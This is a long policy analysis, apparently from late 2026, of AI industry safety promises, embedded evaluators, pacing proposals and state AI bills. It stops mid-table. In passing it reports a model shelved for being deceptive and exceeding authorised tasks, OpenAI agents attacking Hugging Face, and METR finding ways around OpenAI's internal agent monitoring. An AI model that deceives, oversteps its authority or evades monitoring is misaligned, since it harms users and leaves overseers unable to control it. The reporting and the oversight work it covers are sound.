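Hassabis wants the industry to fund the standards body he proposed in July. Industry money could pay for engineers whom a government agency might struggle to hire, but it would also make the body depend on the companies it judged. Parekh wrote that Hassabis and Altman both backed Amodei's September essay within hours. Altman replied in a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier".

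OpenAI's position on openness is less clear. It signed the open-weights letter. Days later, Altman told reporters in Washington that open source was an "important part of the ecosystem". He also said he was open to mandatory testing before release, though the "right version matters a lot". Mowshowitz, who collected these remarks in *AI #179 Part 2*, thought the signature meant nothing.

The two positions are compatible if OpenAI wants openness for ordinary models and controls for the strongest. Its leaders drew a similar line in a 2023 post on governing superintelligence, where they called for "strong public oversight" of the most powerful systems and distinguished them from far less powerful technology. It is unclear whether Altman's "right version" would let the government stop a developer from publishing the weights of a very capable model that failed a safety test.

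His 30 November proposal with Brockman was about capability, whether a model is open or closed. They suggested measuring it by perplexity, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had done a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To score it, researchers take the probability *p* that it gave to each token that really came next, average the logarithms over a text of *N* tokens, and reverse the sign:

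loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If the probability were one half, its perplexity would be 2. Lower scores mean better predictions, so a threshold would be a score that companies agreed not to go below until they had shown adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Constantin pointed out that they didn't say where it should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

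Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate, but listed three drawbacks. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could easily game it, and a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Researchers measure loss before that stage, so a company at the limit could keep the same base model and go on making it better at writing code or hacking.

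Limits on compute have a similar weakness. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A law that covered only models above that amount would have missed them. Regulators will probably need several measures and will have to keep revising them.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing the scores gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Because the disclosure gave up some competitive advantage, it is a small sign of sincerity. But outsiders still have to take OpenAI's word for the scores, whereas anyone can measure the perplexity of a base model whose weights are public.

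### A petition from inside the companies

In the July petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of the leading companies asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wanted the option of slowing down later, not an immediate pause. Their request concerned the speed of automated research, not the release of weights.

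In an open letter that Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, employees of frontier AI labs wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but whatever the others do, it gains by going faster.

The petition's signatories wanted an outside power to restrain their employers, yet Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. Amodei signed it himself, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The petition therefore wasn't a revolt, though some employees may have meant it to put pressure on their bosses.

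The employees had said that no company could slow down without the government, but some legislators wanted the companies to act first. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier laboratories to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework "immediately", in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Lifland's group argued in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* that the US government needed essentially no further preparation to require American companies to slow down.

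### Critics of the companies who also oppose release

Mowshowitz distrusts the companies but still opposes publishing the strongest models. One of his headings reads "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". He argues that no law can both let everyone publish any model under any circumstances and deal with catastrophic risks. He is right if published weights could cause a catastrophe, but many defenders of openness doubt that they could.

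The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, shows the difficulty of applying binding rules to open models. It would require large providers to be able to shut a model down in a crisis. Nobody can do that to downloaded weights, and the bill in effect exempts them. Oddly, the law would therefore make only closed models easier to stop. Mowshowitz supported the bill as a narrow measure despite the exemption.

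The PauseAI campaigners who protested outside Meta also opposed published weights explicitly. Other critics of the companies have concentrated on whether anyone should build such models at all:

- Jacob Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The parts of his resignation post that Nolan quoted attack that race and do not mention open weights.
- The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, gathered more than 50,000 signatures in 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence. It would last until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and "strong public buy-in", according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The campaign group ControlAI also wants governments to prohibit superintelligence.
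- On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported the suit in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

None of these demands is a position on open weights. A ban on building superintelligence would mean there were no superintelligence weights to publish, but a person could support it and still want every permitted model to be open.

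The non-profits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' warnings. Whether or not the leaders were sincere, their public statements that AI could kill everyone make it hard for the companies to argue in court that the danger is imaginary.

### Who would hold the power

Any of these proposals would give someone the power to stop a model, and whoever holds that power might be worse than the companies. The US government has already used export controls to take Fable and Mythos offline. A government that can block a dangerous model can also block one that helps its opponents, or approve a dangerous one because it wants a weapon. President Trump has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a hoax, so his administration might be too lax with some models and too harsh with others.

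Amodei would limit the government's discretion by making its decisions follow a "well-defined administrative process", so that officials can't make "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". States could pass stronger laws, and courts could still hold companies liable. He told Fortune that the need for compute tends to concentrate economic power, but that this is very different from expecting only one or a few companies to exist. He also fears that an authoritarian state could control the strongest AI in the world, which he considers worse. These are reasonable answers, but an administrative process protects people only while the government follows it.

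Altman and Brockman rely more on competition between companies, and say that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they don't say how it would decide. In their 2023 post, OpenAI's leaders said they wanted people around the world to set the bounds for AI democratically, but admitted that they didn't yet know how to design the mechanism. OpenAI also concedes part of the objection in its published principles, which allow for periods when the company might have to trade off some empowerment.

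Mowshowitz replies that the government already has these powers. He wrote that the White House could effectively ban open models without the Kill Switch Act if it wanted to. This is true, but officials are more tempted to use a power that is routine than one they have to improvise. Lifland admits there are "many huge problems" with letting the government block models, but still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

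Karpf worries more about companies that police themselves. He argued that banks accept supervisors in their offices because the law requires it, and that evaluators whom an AI company merely invites would be far weaker. He added that many evaluators would eventually apply for jobs at the company if they earned a fifth of what the employees beside them did. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron's fraud came to light. His objection also has some force against Hassabis's industry-funded body, although federal oversight might help.

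Campaigners for a halt could reply that nobody can abuse a superintelligence that doesn't exist. But a halt would need inspectors too, with access to large data centres in every country that might cheat. Their job would leave less room for favouritism than a licensing office's, because they would only have to find out whether a forbidden training run was taking place, not decide which company's model was safe enough to sell.

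## Whether the companies have kept their safety promises

Binding rules matter less if companies keep their voluntary safety promises. They have made many since 2023, and outsiders have had time to check some of them.

### Grading many promises at once

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased weights from theft, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and publishing what their models can and can't do. Nobody had the job of checking whether the companies kept them.

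Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators. They split the commitments into these indicators using the White House's own wording, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 results, and the whole team settled the rest.

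OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 76.7%. The average was 53.3%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero. The study reports the average for that commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual scores it describes.

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that kept a promise in private would score the same as one that ignored it. This matters most for weight security, because describing defences in detail may help a thief. The scores can also be too generous. Companies that make no images or audio passed the watermarking indicators by default. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

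The individual indicators are more informative than the totals. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let a government institute test their models directly. None of the sixteen got credit for helping citizens understand the technology.

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed a further set of commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. Two days before the Paris summit, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, posted a list of published frameworks that included eight of the sixteen companies. Z.ai, which had signed under its earlier name, Zhipu, had still not published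 a framework in the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

The companies have done worse at keeping their promise to hold back dangerous models. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which had all signed the commitments at Seoul, had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger limit. They had also gradually dropped earlier bans on military uses of their models.

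Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the 2026 AI Safety Index, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 on a scale where an A is worth 4, and warns that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs. No company got more than a C- in existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very powerful AI.

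These grades cover safety practice in general, so a company could get a poor one without breaking any promise. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the reviewers again relied mostly on what companies had published, along with a survey that only five of the nine answered. The three companies with failing grades, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, were among the four that didn't answer. Mistral complained that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls.

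The reviewers also have known views on AI. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, and the panel included David Krueger and the president of Encode, the group where Anthropic's critic Nathan Calvin works. A panel less worried about AI might well have given higher grades. But the finding about pause pledges doesn't depend much on who graded, because anyone can compare a company's old policy with its new one.

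Critics sometimes count a change of tone as a broken promise. ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* contrasts Altman's old warning that bad AI could mean "lights out for all of us" with his later, milder forecasts. He may have been inconsistent, but changing a forecast doesn't break a promise. ControlAI also says Anthropic promised not to advance the state of the art, and compares this with the launch of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic advertised as raising the industry's bar. The launch would have broken that promise if Anthropic had made it in those terms, so the exact wording and date matter.

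### OpenAI's fifth of its compute

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years, which meant providing that much computing power by the summer of 2027.

The team lasted ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that the team had at times been "struggling for compute". That month, Fortune spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. It reported that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to getting a fifth.

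OpenAI had promised less than people usually remember, because the share applied only to compute it had secured by mid-2023. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it had 100 units of computing capacity then and tripled its capacity every year. The promised fifth would be 20 units. Three years later, OpenAI would have 2,700 units, so keeping the pledge would have taken less than 1% of its capacity, down from 20% at the start.

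OpenAI's defenders could say that other teams also do safety research and that the four years aren't over. But the company never defined which work would count toward the promise, so outsiders can't calculate the total. Fortune's sources were anonymous, and some may have left on bad terms, but Leike complained under his own name. Disbanding the team that was supposed to get the compute is also hard to reconcile with the promise.

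### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic announced in March 2023 that it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards, and it made that commitment in September in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set safety levels that required stricter security and testing for more capable models. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models became too capable for its safeguards. To keep this promise, it would have to pause or delay even if OpenAI and Google carried on.

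In the third version, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally. It kept capability thresholds and promised regular reports on risk. Anthropic publicly replaced its earlier promise with a weaker one, which isn't quite the same as breaking it.

Amodei's defence, as Mowshowitz summarised it, was that the company needed flexibility. Jared Kaplan had told Time magazine in February that no one would be helped if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead. This is the company's usual argument for staying near the front, and it is a serious one. Stopping alone would also make it harder for Anthropic to do safety research on the most capable models.

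The safety index's reviewers called the industry's changes a "moving goalpost" and asked Anthropic to reverse its own. One of them, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, said companies had abandoned commitments to release systems only with suitable safety measures and were now planning to release them "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His criticism is harsher than the change in Anthropic's policy alone would justify, since the company still tests its models and holds some back.

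A better reply is that Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. A promise to stop alone only matters when other companies are carrying on. If rivals' progress is a good reason to drop the promise, the promise never covered the situation it was written for. Anthropic may have hoped that governments or other companies would adopt similar rules before the promise became difficult to keep, but they mostly didn't. If it did hope for this, it probably meant the promise and misjudged how difficult keeping it would be.

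Amodei's newer promise is that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. This is weaker than the promise in the first policy because it depends on what the company's leaders believe, and nobody outside can tell when they have changed their minds.

The policy's remaining thresholds are easier to check. Under the version in force since July 2026, AI counts as having "dramatically accelerated" progress when two conditions hold. Anthropic's capabilities must be improving, or look set to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its own development. Automated research must also plausibly be the cause, rather than extra compute or some other input. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

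METR had people inside Anthropic at the time. It found that scores on the company's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The 1.9 estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold already.

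The estimate is too uncertain to settle the matter, since the threshold lies well inside the confidence interval. METR similarly disagreed with Anthropic about the models of mid-July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can dispute this only because Anthropic set a numerical threshold and let someone else measure its models against it. But under the current policy, crossing a threshold no longer commits the company to stop by itself.

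### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The White House commitments of 2023 included "empowering trust and safety teams". Wang and colleagues took this to mean that a company names such a team and gives it enough resources or the authority to deal with risks. Based on evidence through the end of 2024, OpenAI failed that indicator, one of only five it missed.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both the company's and the researchers' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

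The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

An outsider who hasn't seen the messages and the policies can't tell who is right, and both sides may be partly right. The researchers could have broken a real rule about confidential information while trying to help an evaluator do its work. Even if they did, their former colleagues might learn to say less to evaluators. The timing was bad for OpenAI because less than a month earlier Altman had promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

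But OpenAI didn't prevent METR from publishing criticism. On 22 October, METR reported on a three-week test of the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and listed several new ways around it. This is evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI wanted to silence METR altogether, but much weaker evidence about how freely OpenAI's own staff can talk to METR.

### Two models held back

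The companies also promised the White House that they would make sure their products were safe before releasing them to the public. The wording lets each company decide what is safe. A fair test is whether a company ever holds back a finished model it could sell.

Anthropic kept its Mythos-class models from general release from February to June 2026 because of their hacking ability. Amodei says the company gave up a lead by doing so, and four months without general sales of its best model were also bound to cost it revenue.

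Anthropic could have got most of the publicity from a delay of a few weeks, so the longer delay is good evidence that it took the danger of misuse seriously. The delay is much weaker evidence that it took loss of control seriously, because a company can keep using a model internally while the public waits. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release is inadequate for managing risk, since models can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has access to them.

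On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

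OpenAI had a standard and held the model back when it failed, though the delay was short. Safety and commercial interest largely favored the same decision. A company that cared only about revenue might have released the model with a warning, but it might also have shelved it, because customers don't want an agent that lies to them or exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI had spent the summer explaining why its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The safety index recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its internal safety advisers, a power the leaders apparently had no wish to use in September.

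### What the embedded evaluators can see

In September, Amodei promised embedded evaluators with "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether his company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how they are trained. Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September. To keep either promise, a company would have to let outsiders see roughly what its own safety staff see and publish what they conclude.

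Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. It gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). They have about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in certain categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

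Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators who have seen the evidence can instead tell the public what they conclude from it. Anthropic also said it was working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations. The terms vary a good deal:

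| Evaluator | What it examines | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and incidents | Six people; no veto on publication; redactions in set categories |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine the people overseeing them, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material |
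| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR chooses its priorities, within that run and the agreed access |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and similar faults | Six weeks on site; findings for both OpenAI and the public |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

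Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats it as essential that Apollo has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can't have a finding removed merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

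NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted several complaints from Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale. Only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before the conversation can continue. She thinks conversations with staff matter because staff can tell evaluators what they are missing.

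OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who runs the programme, said the assessors had deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for judging safety claims. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) was glad that OpenAI chose credible organisations when nobody was forcing it to, but concluded that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and didn't mention what Altman had said on 12 September.

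Mowshowitz seems right about this. Four months on a fixed set of questions is useful, and much more than outsiders had a few years ago, when METR worked under confidentiality agreements and without enough access for a proper evaluation. But an employee can drop in on a meeting or read an argument between colleagues, and may discover a problem that nobody thought to put in the contract.

Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise, but readers still have to take much of the first big report from inside the company on trust. METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked there from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny. They took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could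 share their main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. A critic worried about a race should partly accept that reason, though a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same one. METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. This assessment began before the September pledge, and its terms let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't already public. Later reports ought to show more under the narrower redaction categories announced in October.

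Some critics think METR can't do the job at all. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR itself has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those companies' staff, which might require an accountant in the same position with a client to step aside.

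METR's record answers part of this, because it shows that METR is willing to embarrass Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. METR has also published weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring. It doesn't depend on Anthropic for money, having raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But Gyges is right that METR lacks authority over the company, which was also Karpf's objection to evaluators whom a company merely invites. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on actual decisions.

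### Why some promises held

These are only a handful of cases, so any pattern is tentative. Cost only partly explains which promises the companies kept. Anthropic delayed Mythos despite the expense. OpenAI apparently never gave the team the promised fifth of its mid-2023 compute, though that amount would have been a shrinking share of its budget.

The difference may be whether the company knew what it would lose when it made the commitment. Anthropic and OpenAI knew roughly what they would lose by holding back Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra, and they could end the delay whenever they chose. With the compute pledge and the promise to stop, both companies had committed years ahead to a sacrifice they couldn't measure. So the leaders have shown that they will sometimes give up money for safety. They have a much worse record of keeping an old promise when they now want to do something else, and a person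 worried about a race would need that from them most.

Precise wording makes a failure easier to see but doesn't prevent it. The safety frameworks that companies had published by the Paris summit were easy to count, but nobody can say with confidence whether OpenAI has empowered its safety teams, even after it fired three of their members. "Employee-like access" is less precise than the first promise and more precise than the second, and OpenAI has taken advantage of its ambiguity. Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause even though it was among the most precise that any company had made.

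Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report what they have done in a form the public can check, for example six months after making a commitment. Outside checks go further, because the company can't choose all the evidence. METR has already shown the value of outside checks by disputing Anthropic's reading of its own thresholds. The first of OpenAI's longer assessments, a four-month one by Apollo Research, should end in March 2027. If Apollo finds something seriously wrong and OpenAI lets it publish the evidence, Altman's promise will look much better than it does now.

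## Whether the rules they ask for protect them from rivals

Unlike a voluntary promise, a law can still bind a company after its leaders change their minds. Most of the leaders say they want such laws, but Sacks, McNamee and other sceptics think the laws would mainly protect the companies asking for them. This claim is easier to check than what the leaders believe, because anyone can read a bill to see who would pay and who is exempt, and can look into whether a company tried to strengthen or weaken it.

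### How a rule can help the firms it restrains

*The Theory of Economic Regulation*, published by the economist George Stigler in 1971, is the best-known statement of the theory of regulatory capture. Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. A rule that raises prices slightly costs each customer too little to be worth fighting, but it may earn a few firms enough to pay for years of lobbying. Stigler thought established firms were especially keen to control who could enter their market. One of his examples was the American board that licensed airlines, which had not let in any new major carriers since 1938. Gold's forecast that AI safety rules will end in capture is in this tradition.

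In 1983, Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a related strategy they called raising rivals' costs. A firm can profit from a rule that makes its own business more expensive, as long as the rule hurts its competitors more. So a law that would cost Anthropic money might still benefit the company.

Rules often hurt small firms most, because much of the cost of obeying them is the same for a firm of any size. Suppose testing, lawyers and paperwork cost every AI developer $5 million a year.

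| Developer's annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | The same, if developers under $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% | 0% |
| $400 million | 1.25% | 0% |
| $600 million | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Without the exemption, the rules cost the smallest developer a quarter of its revenue and the largest very little. The exemption removes this cost for small developers, so the heaviest burden falls on companies just above the threshold. Those may be the companies about to challenge the leaders, but a cost of 0.83% would rarely stop them.

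The sum leaves out requirements that some developers can't meet however much they spend. For example, the developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it after release. The sum also leaves out Anthropic's serious rivals, which are OpenAI, Google and the makers of cheap open-weight models. A startup with $20 million in revenue is not much of a threat to Anthropic. Exempting startups is good evidence that a rule won't crush them, but it doesn't show how the rule would affect those larger rivals.

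### California's SB 53

SB 53, which California adopted in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, most of the law's duties apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

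According to the California Assembly's analysis, legislators added a $100 million revenue threshold to the state's AI safety bill in July 2025 to avoid burdening startups. They later raised it to $500 million. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that this exempted all but the largest companies, such as Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The compliance costs therefore fall on the companies that supposedly wanted protection from rivals.

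The cost is also small. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, according to a later California Assembly analysis. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes.

The companies disagreed about the bill. Anthropic endorsed it but said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones. Amodei later said, in the reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduced, that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version and was "not the limiting factor". OpenAI and Meta were among the bill's largest and most vocal opponents, Government Technology reported. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Lehane (2025), asked the governor to let companies satisfy state law by following federal or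 international frameworks instead. After the governor signed the bill, Meta called it "a positive step", KQED reported in *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 53, so they probably didn't expect it to protect them from rivals. The charge that the law protected leading companies fits Anthropic better. Anthropic already published a safety policy and long reports on its models, and the law mostly made other companies do the same. That would have raised costs for OpenAI and Meta, but by too little to win Anthropic many customers.

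Industry influence shows more clearly in what the law leaves out. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills through June 2026, found that modest bills mirroring industry practice became law while the most demanding ones failed. This is a kind of regulatory capture, since the industry gets rules it can easily follow, but it doesn't keep anyone out of the market.

### The two proposals for Massachusetts

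In July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate passed tougher rules as part of an economic development bill. Large developers would have to let outsiders assess the catastrophic risks of their frontier models at least every 120 days. The state would not publish its own verdict and could not use the findings to halt development, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026).

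The Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), the amendment that set out these duties, would give evaluators access to a company's most capable models and to unredacted versions of its published safety documents. The evaluators would say publicly whether they disagreed with the company's view of the risks. A separate yearly audit would check whether the company had obeyed the law. The company could pay the evaluators if no other funding existed, but the payment could not depend on the result. The rules would apply only to laboratories with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines could reach $3 million, according to CFi.CN's *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026).

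Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal for independent model evaluations "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI asked the state to copy Illinois instead, where the governor had signed a law on 6 July requiring yearly audits (PYMNTS, 2026, *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*). The Illinois auditors mainly check whether a company follows its own safety guidelines. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared this to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart every few months. He also warned that the evaluations would delay models that defend against cyberattacks. Google objected that companies couldn't be sure what would count as compliance because no testing standards exist yet (Drecksler, 2026, *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations*).

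Google's objection is reasonable, and the delay could matter if evaluators had to finish before each release. But the amendment sets a regular schedule and doesn't make a release wait for an evaluator's approval.

A sceptic could put more weight on the wording of the Massachusetts amendment. Parts of it match, almost phrase for phrase, a framework for regulating frontier AI that Anthropic (2026) had published in June. Under both, officials would explore "a licensing system" for evaluators and fund "nascent organizations" that want to become evaluators. The evaluator would judge a risk report's analytical rigour and the "appropriateness and materiality" of its redactions. Either the senators' drafters borrowed from Anthropic or both borrowed from somebody else. If the drafters borrowed from Anthropic, a company helped to write its own regulation, as one would expect from Stigler's theory.

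But the borrowed passages add duties. If each evaluation cost $5 million, three a year would take 3% of the revenue of a company at the $500 million line and about 0.02% of Anthropic's. Anthropic might also find it easier to comply than some other large developers, because METR's staff were already working inside it by August. These advantages are real but modest. The law would be a poor way to keep rivals out, because it wouldn't let officials refuse anyone permission to sell a model.

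The Massachusetts bill's evaluation requirement may never take effect. The House version of the bill contains no frontier AI rules, and negotiators have until 5 January to agree on a common text (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). OpenAI would escape the frequent evaluations if the negotiators failed to agree.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

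Anthropic set out its public position in its June framework. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been giving to lawmakers. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describe the draft's main provisions, which differ from the framework in several important ways.

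| Subject | The public framework, June | The leaked draft, October |
|---|---|---|
| State law | Congress should override it only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework, and only narrowly | Overrides state frontier AI laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
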